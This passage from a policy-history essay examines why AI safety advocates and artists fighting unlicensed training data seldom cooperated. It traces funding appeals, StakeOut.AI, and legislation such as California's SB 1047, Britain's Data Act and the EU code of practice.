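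Newton-Rex, who defends artists, sees no conflict between protecting creators and advancing science. He cites AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, which learned from protein structures and did not need artists' work. He meant this to reassure people who expect great benefits from AI. But for someone who fears what AI may do in a laboratory, it is another reason to think that a rule about creative work restricts the wrong thing.

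### Which companies could pay

Kandpal and Raffel expected that only the wealthiest companies could train leading models if they had to pay for all their text in advance. Prices in existing agreements suggest the same. Google reportedly agreed in 2024 to pay Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its users' posts. That is less than a thousandth of what Alphabet invested in 2025, but more than most start-ups ever raise. Royalties would be easier on small companies, which would pay little until they had revenue, but owners will usually choose an upfront payment from Google over a share of a start-up's future revenue.

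Newton-Rex replies that unlicensed scraping already harms newcomers. He cites a study of the 14,000 websites most used for AI training, in which the share that restricted crawlers rose from 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year. Owners who block crawlers to stop OpenAI also block universities and small companies, which can't easily pay to regain access. Licensing might persuade some of these owners to reopen their sites, though probably to paying customers.

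Companies that trained their models before the rule would have a further advantage. They could keep selling those models, use them to write synthetic data, and spend the income on licences, while a newcomer would have to start with whatever text it could afford. Destroying the existing models, as the Concept Art Association proposed in 2022, would remove this advantage, but a legislature would find that much harder to order than to pass a rule for future training. Publicly funded projects would be in the worst position under a strict opt-in. Apertus, for example, depends on free text whose owners haven't objected, and its developers have no product revenue to pay for licences.

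Safety advocates could see some benefit in having fewer developers. A leading company that no longer fears being overtaken can more easily delay a release, and a government has fewer companies to supervise. But the leader may also choose not to slow down. If developers can satisfy the rule by paying, it would mostly slow those furthest from building the systems that safety advocates fear.

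## Why few safety advocates joined the artists

Most of the evidence that a consent rule would barely slow frontier models appeared in 2024 or later, so it can't explain why so few safety advocates helped the artists in 2023, when the lawsuits were new and Ellen was asking for money. Those who did help gave their time, held a webinar and wrote to government agencies, but they seem to have had almost no money to give. A few people explained in forum comments why they stayed out, and others have guessed at the reasons.

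### StakeOut.AI and the Campaign for AI Safety

StakeOut.AI, a non-profit that Park started with Harry Luk and a third founder, came closest to the alliance that Park and Tegmark recommended. It aimed to tell journalists, governments and the public the stories of people whom AI had already harmed. Its launch announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum mentioned unemployed artists, women whose faces had appeared in fake pornography, and parents who feared that AI would replace their children at work and perhaps as a species.

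The founders held a webinar to warn Hollywood actors about the threat to their jobs and safety, and sent comments to the US Copyright Office. The show notes of Into AI Safety's *StakeOut.AI w/ Dr. Peter Park (1)*, the first part of a podcast interview, link to those comments and to a submission for the White House budget office. In the second part, *StakeOut.AI w/ Dr. Peter Park (2)*, Park discussed several "battlegrounds" and put copyright first, ahead of contract clauses that ban AI and of new legislation.

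Much of StakeOut.AI's other work had little to do with artists. It graded proposals for governing AI, and Tegmark presented the scorecard at the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023. It also ran three petitions for safety regulation, a ban on deepfakes and a ban on superintelligence. None of them was specifically about training data. The group offered artists publicity and some lobbying, but had no money to pay for their lawsuits.

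StakeOut.AI dissolved in late February 2024. The podcast's host wrote on one forum that no grant-maker would fund it, and on another, in *StakeOut.AI w/ Dr. Peter Park*, he blamed "funding pressures". He was sympathetic to the group, and the funders have not given their side. He also had ties to Ellen, whose AI Safety Camp supported the podcast and whom he thanked by name.

The launch announcement suggests other reasons why donors may have hesitated. The founders admitted that they had put projects ahead of fundraising in their first months. They apologised for not estimating their probability of success or cost-effectiveness, which donors in effective altruism (a movement that seeks to find where money does the most good) usually expect. They also said StakeOut.AI was not for certain people, including those who still insisted, after years of trying, that the only way to prevent extinction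 was to solve alignment while AI capabilities kept advancing. Donors who had funded technical alignment research for years may have felt targeted. One reader posted a vote of no confidence in the founders and their strategy, arguing that rallying the public could do harm and that the announcement showed little understanding of the trade-offs.

The Campaign for AI Safety, run by Nik Samoylov, did less for artists. In June 2023 it told supporters that it had compiled a list of legal cases against AI companies, including copyright cases. It put most of its effort into other work, including a petition to the Australian parliament, a response to a British policy paper, and a competition for law students to draft a treaty suspending large-scale AI research.

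A reader of the campaign's update guessed that an ordinary DeviantArt member would earn less than a penny a month if artists won royalties from a company like Midjourney. The reply was that this might be true if companies simply shared their current revenue, but that artists who could refuse consent and bargain together might get a meaningful sum. The guess was probably too low, but not by much. If a company divided $100 million a year equally among the 2.32 billion pictures with English captions in LAION-5B, an artist with forty of them would get about 14 cents a month.

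### Whether anyone paid for Ellen's lawsuits

Ellen publicly asked for money on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to fund, about two months before he posted his plan for helping creators. In his appeal, *facilitate lawsuits to restrict corporate ai scaling*, he asked first for six months of pay for himself, and then for enough to fund at least one of four other items.

| Purpose | Amount |
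|---|---|
| Six months' pay for Ellen as coordinator | $40,000 |
| Support for Tony Trupia, who was suing OpenAI without a lawyer | $40,000 |
| Research for a class action by data workers against OpenAI | $45,000 |
| Research for a European copyright case | $45,000 |
| Two legal experts for four weeks, to compare legal routes in Europe | $48,000 |

The list totaled $218,000, less than the Concept Art Association raised from its supporters for lobbying. Only the European items targeted the scraping of creative work, and they would have covered preparation for a lawsuit but not the lawsuit itself.

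Ellen had talked with leaders of the Concept Art Association, the Authors Guild and several other groups, and helped organise a day of meetings in Brussels about legal action. After those meetings, the head of litigation at an organisation concerned with the long-term future decided to "probably" hire the two legal experts, if money could be found. An adviser to a wealthy donor was making the case for it.

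Ellen's account on the website lists dozens of donations to AI Safety Camp and none to the lawsuits. Kerry Vaughan, who commented on the appeal, offered Ellen $500 outside the site to reward his courage in criticising a community he depended on for funding, but didn't say whether the lawsuits were a good idea. Ellen had also applied to Lightspeed, another grant programme, for his own pay. Neither the result of that application nor the wealthy donor's answer seems to be public. Ellen was still looking for donors in October 2024, so he probably never received a large sum for the lawsuits, though he could have received a private gift that wasn't announced.

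### Friends inside the AI companies

One commenter on Ellen's plan objected that "nuisance lawsuits" would turn sympathetic employees of AI companies against safety advocates and convince them that the advocates were acting in bad faith. The commenter accepted protests and lobbying for a moratorium, and would have accepted the lawsuits if they were likely to prevent a catastrophe, but thought they would probably just annoy people. When Ellen replied that years of friendliness had mostly helped the companies grow, the commenter agreed that safety advocates had relied too much on influence from inside. The commenter still wanted to combine that influence with outside pressure, and did not withdraw the objection to lawsuits.

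J C, a commenter on the funding appeal, disagreed with Ellen about how safety advocates had gained influence. Ellen thought the companies had needed the advocates' money, recruits and ideas when they were start-ups but could now ignore them. J C doubted that the advocates had ever had much power to hold anyone to account. J C thought they had gained influence by building trust, which let them argue their case at length and sometimes take part in decisions.

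The AI safety community certainly had ties to OpenAI. Ellen mentioned that Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of AI safety work, had given OpenAI $30 million, and that engineers had joined the company on the advice of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. Someone with colleagues or former students at a company has an obvious reason not to help sue it.

Some people also avoided the subject to protect their own organisations. *Some Thoughts on AI Art*, written by an employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expresses disappointment with a public conversation between a technologist and a popular art channel, and says somebody could do it better. But the employee worried that people would take personal opinions expressed in such a conversation for the institute's, and thought others at well-known organisations had the same problem. This is some of the best evidence available,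 because a person who sympathised with the artists was explaining at the time their own reasons for not speaking up in public.

Fear of offending the companies is a weaker explanation for why advocates who were already offending them didn't join the artists. PauseAI was protesting outside events where OpenAI's chief executive spoke, and the Future of Life Institute had published its open letter. Their organisers had few friendships at the companies left to protect, yet as far as anyone can tell, they didn't fund the artists' lawsuits either. Donors could also have given privately to a legal fund without offending anyone.

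### Free copying and cheap pictures

Some readers of *Some Thoughts on AI Art* disagreed with the artists. One argued that copyright exists so that the public gets more art, and protects artists' incomes only as a means to that end. This reader thought it would be "100% a win for society" if machines could produce art without human labour. Another pointed out that people who enjoy art vastly outnumber those who make it. The writer replied that laws also protect farmers' livelihoods, and that many people feel attached to the artists whose work they like. Other readers sided with the artists. One hoped they would win but did not expect them to, and another wanted developers to give artists better tools instead of replacing them.

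A similar argument arose in 2025, when the Effective Altruism Forum invited members to choose their own topics for a week of debates. One member proposed that effective altruists avoid AI art except in research. The announcement of the debate week had included an AI-generated picture of Bulby, a cartoon character. The member argued that such pictures relied on scraped work and advertised OpenAI's products, and that using them could damage an alliance with people worried about AI's present harms.

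Many commenters thought the harm was negligible. They argued that a generated picture took no work from illustrators if nobody would have hired one for the blog post anyway. One calculated that even 10,000 generated pictures a year would raise an average American household's electricity use by only about 0.3%. Another said his wife had made 20 realistic pictures of land disputes for a conflict mediation course in Uganda, where she could not have afforded an artist. But a young reader thought AI art was hypocritical on a website about the dangers of AI, and expected friends to feel the same. A member who supported slowing AI proposed a boycott of systems that replace people. He compared it to veganism, but thought it was more likely to spread because many artists already supported the idea.

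People's opinions about copyright did not always determine what they thought of the artists as allies. One member called the unpaid use of artists' work an "original sin" of AI but still voted to use the pictures, because they saw Bulby as a small bit of fun. Another felt little obligation to respect intellectual property but found it hard to say what a movement should do if it wanted a coalition with people who did.

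This debate was almost two years after Ellen's appeal, so it is weak evidence about anyone's motives in 2023. Wanting cheap pictures also doesn't rule out supporting the lawsuits, since someone could illustrate a blog with Midjourney and still pay lawyers to slow its developer down. Sympathy for free copying may explain why many safety advocates were unmoved by the artists' complaints, but it explains less well why people who badly wanted to slow AI turned down a chance to do it.

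### Donors and public campaigns

StakeOut.AI's founders blamed a taboo against openly backing a grassroots campaign. They had spoken individually to more than 100 people in effective altruism, and many had privately supported the group. But the founder of another non-profit advised them not to name these supporters without permission. The founders concluded that people feared public support would harm their careers.

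Other appeals did no better. Ekō, a group that campaigns against corporate abuses, asked on Manifund for $100,000 to set up a centre for campaigns about AI companies, and raised nothing. In late 2024 a donor called Austin, who had offered money to AI Safety Camp, told Ellen he was hesitant about the camp's projects to stop or pause AI. He disliked the polarisation they caused, and said that if he had to choose a side, he might prefer more powerful AI sooner. Ellen replied that the camp had hosted only about five such projects that year, and roughly five times as many on other subjects.

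Austin's comment shows that at least one donor objected to slowing AI, regardless of who did it or how. That objection would have applied to the artists' lawsuits too. But he still offered to support the camp, and less controversial work was also short of money. The camp nearly cancelled its tenth edition, although most of its projects were about technical safety. Some public campaigning did get donor funding. Ellen helped arrange $50,000 for a documentary maker who worked with a screenwriter experienced in AI issues.

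Donors may also have objected to the applicants. J C complained that Ellen was asking the community for what amounted to $80,000 a year while regularly insulting it on Twitter, and quoted several of his posts. People who doubted Ellen's tact could reasonably question whether he should manage a delicate coalition. Ellen said the quotations represented his views well and that he had lost patience after more than a hundred conversations with people who then carried on as before. Vaughan thought that refusing someone money for criticising the community would set a bad precedent.

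J C also wrote, without promising anything, that it would be better to pay Ellen to lead a protest march than to coordinate lawsuits. This suggests that not all donors were afraid of public campaigns. J C disliked this legal plan and the person proposing it, but might have supported a more public campaign.

Only the funders' own records could show how often each of these reasons mattered to them. Those records would have to include approved applications, because a funder who rejected StakeOut.AI may have rejected most technical proposals that month too. Finding out individual safety advocates' reasons would have required a survey in 2023, and nobody seems to have run one. Many advocates may never have heard of the idea. Ellen's plan drew only 30 comments, many of them his own replies.

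Funding has since become much easier to get for some kinds of work. In 2026 Kairos, which supports AI safety groups at universities, raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), about 230 times the total Ellen had asked for.

### Computing power, testing and the speed of lawsuits

Ellen noticed in 2023 that people working on AI governance mostly wanted rules for testing models and preventing catastrophes. Such rules apply directly to the systems they feared, whereas a lawsuit over scraped pictures would affect those systems indirectly, if at all.

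Advocates could prefer other rules and still address training data, however. The commenter on Ellen's plan who would rather have put new money into a global moratorium wanted governments to limit both the computing power and the data that developers could use. StakeOut.AI graded proposals for governing AI and also wrote to the Copyright Office.

The same commenter expected OpenAI to delay any order through appeals until it was too late to matter. He thought a moratorium could be quicker, and that it might need only 1% to 10% of the people who opposed building superhuman AI to protest or call their representatives. He estimated that 63% of the public opposed it. If he meant American adults, that would require about 1.6 million to 16 million people, compared with the 5,191 who donated to the Concept Art Association's fundraiser. Ellen called this strategy a "Hail Mary" and argued that many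 small lawsuits, each involving only a few parties, could go ahead at once.

A reader of *Some Thoughts on AI Art* had noticed that people who expected very powerful AI soon thought copyright would shortly be a minor issue, while people who expected it later thought courts and legislatures had time to deal with it. So neither group had much reason to hurry to the artists' aid.

Of the reasons people gave at the time, the slowness of lawsuits has held up best. American courts still haven't decided whether the companies that used the artists' pictures can rely on fair use. But the commenter's alternative, a moratorium, has been no quicker, since governments haven't agreed to one either. Slow courts also don't explain why so few safety advocates did quick, easy things such as writing to the Copyright Office or publicly endorsing the artists' demand for consent. The most likely explanation is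 that most of them didn't oppose the artists but had other work they considered more important. A taboo or a fear of the companies is a less likely explanation.

Park and Tegmark's explanation, that people whom AI has not yet harmed underestimate the threat, fits safety advocates badly, because they already expected AI to outperform everyone and worried about little else. It may well be true of accountants or lawyers. Park and Tegmark based their view on a mathematical model and historical examples, and did not ask anyone why they had stayed out. Ellen thought safety advocates deferred to company leaders because they saw the leaders as the stronger side. He was also interpreting other people's motives, but he had at least talked with many safety advocates.

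### Why the artists worked with AI ethics researchers

The artists made little effort to win over safety advocates either. Neither Ortiz nor the Concept Art Association appears to have taken a public position on the warnings about extinction. They objected to what had already happened. In April 2023, a month after the open letter, *AI's Impact on Artists* (Wakelee-Lynch, 2023) described how people were using generators to copy Ortiz's work.

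Other artists had similar worries. *Glaze* (2023) reports a survey of 1,207 people, nearly all of them professional artists, about AI that imitates an artist's style. About half of the artists worked part-time or freelance. Of the artists, 97% expected this imitation to make some artists' jobs less secure, 88% thought it would discourage new students, and 78% expected it to affect their own jobs. The project also gave artists a program they could use immediately. Glaze changes a picture slightly so that a model trained on it learns a distorted version of the artist's style. This was more useful to an artist worried about next month's commissions than a treaty on superintelligence would have been.

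AI ethics researchers gave the artists academic support for their wider argument. *AI Art and its Impact on Artists* (2023) examined economic losses, damage to artists' reputations, plagiarism and copyright infringement. Working artists helped write it, as did Timnit Gebru and Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies the harm AI does to people now. They wanted to prevent these harms while keeping the benefits of image generators, which was close to what Ortiz told the Senate. A safety advocate who wanted a global pause would have been asking her to support a measure she had not proposed.

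The ethics researchers had also become interested early. In November 2022 Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender devoted an episode of their podcast to whether AI art was really art. Park and Tegmark cite Bender's announcement of the episode as an example of playing down AI, a habit they say led some artists to wait instead of acting while the generators were still weak. They also quote an artist who felt torn in December 2022 because other artists they respected disagreed about whether to resist. The quotation shows that some artists hesitated, but it doesn't connect their hesitation to Bender. Others were organising within weeks of the episode, through the ArtStation protest and the Concept Art Association's fundraiser.

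Artists who learned about AI safety from these researchers probably heard little good about it. Gebru, Bender and two colleagues replied to the open letter by criticising its focus on hypothetical future dangers and listing large-scale data theft among the harms already happening. Ellen reported that ethics researchers resented how much money safety organisations had and how little they spent on people AI was already hurting. He largely agreed with them, which helps explain his quarrel with J C.

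Artists also had a practical reason to be cautious. An ally who supports a copyright suit only to slow AI down may lose interest if the suit doesn't do that, or may object if the artists accept money and let training continue. StakeOut.AI's founders saw this danger and promised to be open about all the risks they cared about so that nobody would feel tricked. Ellen offered creators funding without conditions, which would have solved much of the problem, but he found none. The artists had little to gain from allying with a movement that brought them hardly any money and whose members disagreed about slowing AI down.

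Since then, artists' opinions of AI seem to have hardened. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) cites a survey from the same year in which 99% of the artists who responded disliked AI and 85% refused to use it. Artists who detest AI may be more likely to answer such a survey, but the figures still suggest that a campaign to stop AI would get more support from artists now than in 2022. Campaigners would still have trouble finding an organisation that speaks for most artists. In the survey behind *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026), 38% of artists worked in an industry with organised labour, but only 12% belonged to a union.

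## What happened when the two groups met over legislation

Since 2024, legislators in California, Washington, London and Brussels have worked on AI laws that mattered to both creators and safety advocates. Most of the creators who took part were actors, musicians and authors who were famous or backed by a union, and fewer were illustrators like those who had started the lawsuits. Creators and safety advocates cooperated most closely on a California bill that did not cover training data. The two groups seem never to have campaigned together for a consent rule.

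| Measure | Training data | Catastrophic risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | No copyright or consent rule | Safety plans, audits and a shutdown capability for the largest models | Newsom vetoed it |
| Federal ban on state AI laws (2025) | Would have blocked many state disclosure rules | Would have blocked state safety laws | The Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act (2025) | Express consent before use | Nothing | Not law |
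| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Developers hand it to the government on request | Government testing before release | Not law |
| United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act (2025) | Government reports, but no new duty on developers | Nothing | Law |
| European Union's code of practice (2025) | Developers respect opt-outs | Developers of the most capable models assess and reduce severe risks | In use, voluntary |

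### Hollywood and SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million to train. It required developers to write a safety plan before training such a model, be able to shut it down, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. They could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as helping someone build a biological weapon or cause $500 million of damage in a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Stable Diffusion cost well under $1 million to train, far below the threshold, and the bill offered illustrators nothing for their copyright dispute.

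SAG-AFTRA, the American screen actors' union, with 160,000 members, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom in support of the AI safety bill. The union raised the risks of cyberattacks and bioweapons, as well as the fake pornography and stolen likenesses its members already faced. The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024) said the bill wasn't designed for the union's main concerns, but the union seemed to see strategic value in joining. On 24 September 2024, more than 125 actors, directors, producers and musicians also wrote to Newsom asking him to sign, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024). Variety identified the group behind this letter as "Artists for Safe AI".

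The signatories thanked Newsom for two laws he had signed a week earlier, which restrict the use of digital replicas of performers. They wrote that SB 1047 was "not about protecting artists" but about protecting everyone. In their 2023 strike, the actors had won a rule requiring studios to get a performer's informed consent before making a digital replica. But that rule covers a performer's face and voice and does not stop anyone from training a model on a film.

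The two groups coordinated on SB 1047. The Center for AI Safety's political arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, sponsored the bill with Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the sponsors counted more than 180 artists, mostly from Hollywood, among their supporters. They also offered journalists interviews with union leaders and the actors Sean Astin and Mark Ruffalo, arranged through a contact at the Center for AI Safety. On the Effective Altruism Forum, *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist* asked readers to share posts by Ruffalo, Joseph Gordon-Levitt and the center's director, Dan Hendrycks.

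Safety advocates did not necessarily write the actors' arguments for them. *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill*, in The Verge, cites an anonymous person in touch with the signatories who said that one of them had written the letter and many had read the whole bill. The union was tracking 18 other state and federal AI bills, mostly on matters such as replicas and copyright, and had never before backed an AI bill outside its own industry. The comedian Adam Conover called much of the talk about a robot uprising "fluff and BS and marketing", but he supported SB 1047 and thought the billionaires running the industry were causing real risks. He and the bill's sponsors could therefore agree on a law without agreeing about extinction, roughly as Ellen and Futerman had predicted in 2023.

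Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that it regulated models by size and cost, although a small specialised model might be just as dangerous, and that it held large models to strict standards even for basic tasks. The day before, he had signed AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, including whether any of it is under copyright. The National Association of Voice Actors had asked him to sign both bills. Creators got a modest disclosure law and the replica laws, while the safety advocates' main bill failed. The same anonymous person said some of the celebrities felt that Newsom had "played them" by signing the replica bills so publicly.

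Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53*, 2025). It requires the largest developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents, which is less than SB 1047 would have required. The 2024 campaign may have made it hard for Newsom to refuse some law of this kind, but he had already promised in his veto message to keep working on one, so it is hard to credit the actors in particular.

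It is also hard to find safety organisations that supported artists' legislation in return. In 2025 SAG-AFTRA supported AB 412, which would require developers to list the copyrighted works they had trained on. KQED's *Hollywood Actors Take the Fight Against AI to Sacramento* quoted the bill's author as saying that it "merely provides the copyright holder with notice". Its sponsors included the union, a large talent agency, the voice actors and the Concept Art Association, but apparently no safety group. The bill did not pass that year. Safety advocates may have helped quietly, since a list of sponsors leaves out people who only wrote letters or made calls, but they did not give AB 412 anything like the publicity that Hollywood had given SB 1047.

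### The ban on state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. In the Senate, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a five-year version with Ted Cruz, the ban's main advocate there. Their version exempted state laws on child safety and on people's names and likenesses, provided the laws did not burden AI too heavily. Tennessee had passed a likeness law in 2024 to stop AI programs from imitating musicians' voices. Blackburn withdrew from the deal almost at once, and early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

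Creators and safety advocates both opposed the ban, but safety advocates wanted states to be free to pass bills like Wiener's, while performers wanted to keep the replica laws. Neither group was defending a consent rule for training, because federal copyright law generally prevents states from creating rights similar to copyright. A state can require disclosure, as California did, but illustrators would still have needed Congress or the federal courts to give them a veto over training on their work.

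The vote was also a smaller victory for either group than the margin suggests, because Cruz himself voted to remove the ban once he had clearly lost. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Anton Leicht credited popular opposition that reached senators through Blackburn and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon. He thought PauseAI's contribution "paled dramatically" beside Bannon's. Parents' groups and state officials of both parties had also objected. The ban had so many opponents that nobody can say whether it would have survived without opposition from the artists or the safety advocates.

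Republican leaders tried again that autumn to pass the ban, this time through the annual defence bill. Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* presents a letter of protest from more than 250 organisations, including SAG-AFTRA, the software foundation Mozilla and a children's advocacy institute. Congress left the ban out of the defence bill, but in December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In February 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to senators against overriding state laws, together with the Future of Life Institute, the youth group Encode and many child-safety organisations. The repeated attempts to override state laws have held the coalition together for longer than SB 1047 did.

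But Congress can split such a coalition by offering some of its members what they want. The White House's *A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends protecting creators from AI output that infringes their work, which would help film studios more than illustrators. Blackburn has since proposed a single federal rulebook of her own. In *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence*, she promises to protect children and creators' intellectual property, and lists the record industry's trade association, the film studios' association and a Nashville songwriters' group among her supporters. If creators get enough from such a law, they have less reason to defend the states' freedom to regulate AI. Safety advocates would then need the same law to deal with catastrophic risks, or have to defend state laws like SB 53 without the creators.

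The history of American copyright suggests that a bargain in Congress might give creators money instead of a veto. At a conference recorded in Silicon Flatirons' *AI and the Future of Copyright Politics* (2026), Pamela Samuelson, a law professor at Berkeley, described earlier disputes. In the 1970s publishers wanted a licence for every photocopy, while librarians wanted broad exemptions. Congress left most of the question to the courts. In 1992 it allowed people to make private copies on digital tape in return for a levy on tapes and recorders to pay copyright owners. The computer industry won an exemption for hard drives, and people soon copied music on computers instead. Samuelson finds collective licensing for AI attractive but doubts it can be made to work.

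### Two bills from the same senators

In July 2025, Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, introduced the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, which was much closer to what artists had asked for. Under the bill, people could sue a company that used their personal data or copyrighted work without express prior consent, including for training AI. Ortiz and McKernan had lost their claims because they had not registered their copyrights, but the bill did not require registration. Each successful plaintiff could get at least $1,000 in damages, which would total at least a billion dollars if a million people sued together and won. A judge could also order the company to stop.

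Hawley's bill would set an opt-in rule for text as well as pictures, so silence would count as refusal. It is the only measure in the table that could slow the development of frontier models by depriving them of data. Five days before introducing the bill, Hawley held a hearing on AI companies' use of pirated books, at which the novelist David Baldacci testified.

In September 2025 the two senators introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require the Department of Energy to test models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The tests would look for dangers such as loss of human control or use as a weapon by an enemy. A developer that released an untested model would pay at least $1 million a day. Developers would also have to give the department their training data on request. Officials would use the data to judge how dangerous a model was, and nothing in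 the bill requires them to ask whether the data's owners had agreed to its use.

Hawley and Blumenthal are the clearest example of powerful people who want both a consent rule and safety testing. They didn't need an alliance between artists and safety advocates to reach that position. By writing two bills, they let a colleague vote for testing without taking a side on fair use. Separate bills make sense if the aim is to pass at least one, but they give neither group a reason to work for the other's bill. There seems to have been no joint campaign, and neither bill has become law.

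### Britain's Data Act

In Britain the creators fought mostly without safety advocates. In December 2024 the government proposed a copyright exception that would let companies train on any work unless its owner had opted out. Baroness Beeban Kidron, a film director and independent member of the House of Lords, resisted it by proposing amendments to an unrelated data bill. The Lords accepted her amendments in January 2025. They would have made developers with links to Britain obey British copyright law wherever they trained their models. This would have closed the gap that later led Getty to drop its training claim in London.

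The House of Commons, where the government had a large majority, removed the amendments. Kidron then proposed a narrower one, which would have required developers to disclose which works they had used so that copyright owners could enforce their existing rights. More than 400 musicians, writers and others, including Elton John and Dua Lipa, signed a letter of support, and the Lords passed the amendment on 12 May by 272 votes to 125. Peers defeated the government over the issue four times in May and June before giving way.

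The Data (Use and Access) Act became law on 19 June 2025 but did not require developers to disclose their data or ask for consent. It only obliged the government to publish a report on AI and copyright, an assessment of the economic effects and a statement on progress. These publications later helped the creators. In December 2025 the government disclosed that 88% of respondents to its online survey wanted developers to be required to get a licence in every case, while 3% supported its own proposal, an opt-out system. Respondents chose to take part, and many campaigners had urged creators to do so. Still, in March 2026 the government announced that it no longer had a preferred option, which meant the creators had stopped the opt-out system but had not won a new consent rule.

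The Act doesn't mention catastrophic risk. Safety advocates were lobbying the same parliament for a separate law on the most capable models, and by the end of 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians had called on the government to acknowledge the risk of extinction, according to ArtsHub's *Artists can help us fight AI’s existential threats*. The government had planned a short bill on such models, but in June 2025, as the fight with the Lords was ending, ministers reportedly postponed it in favour of a "comprehensive" bill covering both safety and copyright. No such bill has followed.

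This is the closest thing to a test of what happens when a government puts the two issues into one law, and the law was delayed. Copyright was probably not the only cause, since ministers also wanted to stay close to the Trump administration, which opposed regulation. But the dispute with the creators gave ministers a respectable reason to wait, and the safety advocates had done nothing to cause that dispute.

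### Europe's code of practice

The European Union addressed copyright and AI safety in separate chapters of one document, the code of practice of July 2025. The EU's AI Act places duties on everyone who offers a general-purpose model, and the code sets out how a developer can show that it meets them. Independent experts drafted the code in working groups, with comments from about a thousand participants. One group handled transparency and copyright, and three others handled severe risks. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who had supported SB 1047, chaired one of the three risk groups.

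In the copyright chapter, developers promise to obey robots.txt and other machine-readable reservations of rights, to avoid known pirate sites and paywalls when they crawl the web, and to reduce the risk that their models reproduce protected works. They also have to give copyright owners a way to complain. Together, these commitments are a better-organised opt-out. The safety chapter applies only to the most capable models. Under the AI Act, any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is presumed to be one of them. Developers of these models have to assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. They must decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

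Because the code's safety and copyright chapters were separate, creators and safety researchers could take part in the same process without wanting the same things. The drawback for creators was that companies could sign one chapter without the other. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google accepted the whole code, and Meta rejected it. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright provisions an overreach. It still has to comply with the AI Act's copyright duties, but it could endorse safety rules while refusing to promise artists anything more. If the two chapters had been inseparable, xAI might have signed both or, like Meta, neither.

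Around forty organisations of authors, performers and other rights holders complained at the end of July that the code and its accompanying documents failed to protect them. They had wanted developers to disclose enough to show which works they had used, but the code does not require that. Safety advocates could regard the safety chapter as a real but modest gain. They had not needed the creators' help to get it, and they lost nothing when the copyright chapter turned out to be weak.

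### Whether to put AI art on the agenda

By 2025 some safety advocates were campaigning for public support and had to decide what to say about artists. That September, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for an international ban on superintelligence. In *Keep the Coalition Large*, a page that accompanies the book, they respond to people who had urged them to oppose AI art too and send a simpler message against all AI. They decline because they want the coalition to include people who like AI art. They write that anyone who cares about another AI issue should work on it but should not package it with superintelligence.

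Yudkowsky and Soares compare such an alliance with the Cold War, when East and West considered each other a terrible threat but cooperated to avoid nuclear war. The comparison is good but limited, because both governments already believed in the nuclear threat. An illustrator who shares Yudkowsky and Soares's fear of superintelligence can join them whatever she thinks of copyright, but one who has lost half her commissions and doubts that superintelligence is coming is given no reason to join. The actors who supported SB 1047 accepted similar terms, but many of them had just won the digital replica laws they cared about most.

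Yudkowsky and Soares's advice also allows for more limited cooperation. A safety organisation could lobby for AB 412 one month and ask the actors' union to support a safety bill the next, without adding copyright to its platform. Britain's delayed bill is some evidence for keeping the issues separate, and Europe's code shows that legislators can pass rules on both without either group adopting the other's cause.

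Two weeks before the book came out, Leicht argued that safety advocates should not build a popular movement. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* summarised his view as being that AI safety is ill-suited to a broad coalition. He argued that few people will march over technical scenarios, so to grow, a movement would have to draw on anger about jobs, inequality, the environment and technology companies. It would then need a simple demand that stays the same for years, whereas useful safety policy keeps changing. A movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, for example, would have been demanding something unworkable by 2025. Supporters also could not tell whether they were succeeding, because nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction, whereas road safety campaigners can count deaths and change their demands accordingly. Leicht expected more popular causes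 to take over the movement.

The artists' demand for consent fits his description of a cause that could do this. It is easy to explain, it has hardly changed since 2022, and everyone can tell when a court or a legislature has granted it. If a safety movement adopted it, a licensing law might be enough to satisfy the movement's members.

Leicht is still open to work with artists. He recommends small organisations that represent a particular group, and suggests "artists and copyright" as one subject they could take up. His model is Encode, which combined its work for young people with work on laws against AI-generated child abuse material. Such groups can support a safety bill when it suits them without being mistaken for a front.

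That last advantage would depend on who pays them. Leicht warned that officials in the Trump administration were watching where safety groups' money came from and discounting anything they could trace to the big safety donors. He thought senators took the opposition seriously in the fight over state laws because it looked genuine. If safety donors had funded the artists' lawsuits in 2023, as Ellen proposed, AI companies could have accused the artists of speaking for those donors. The accusation would have been unfair, because the artists were angry before anyone offered them money, but lawmakers might have believed it.

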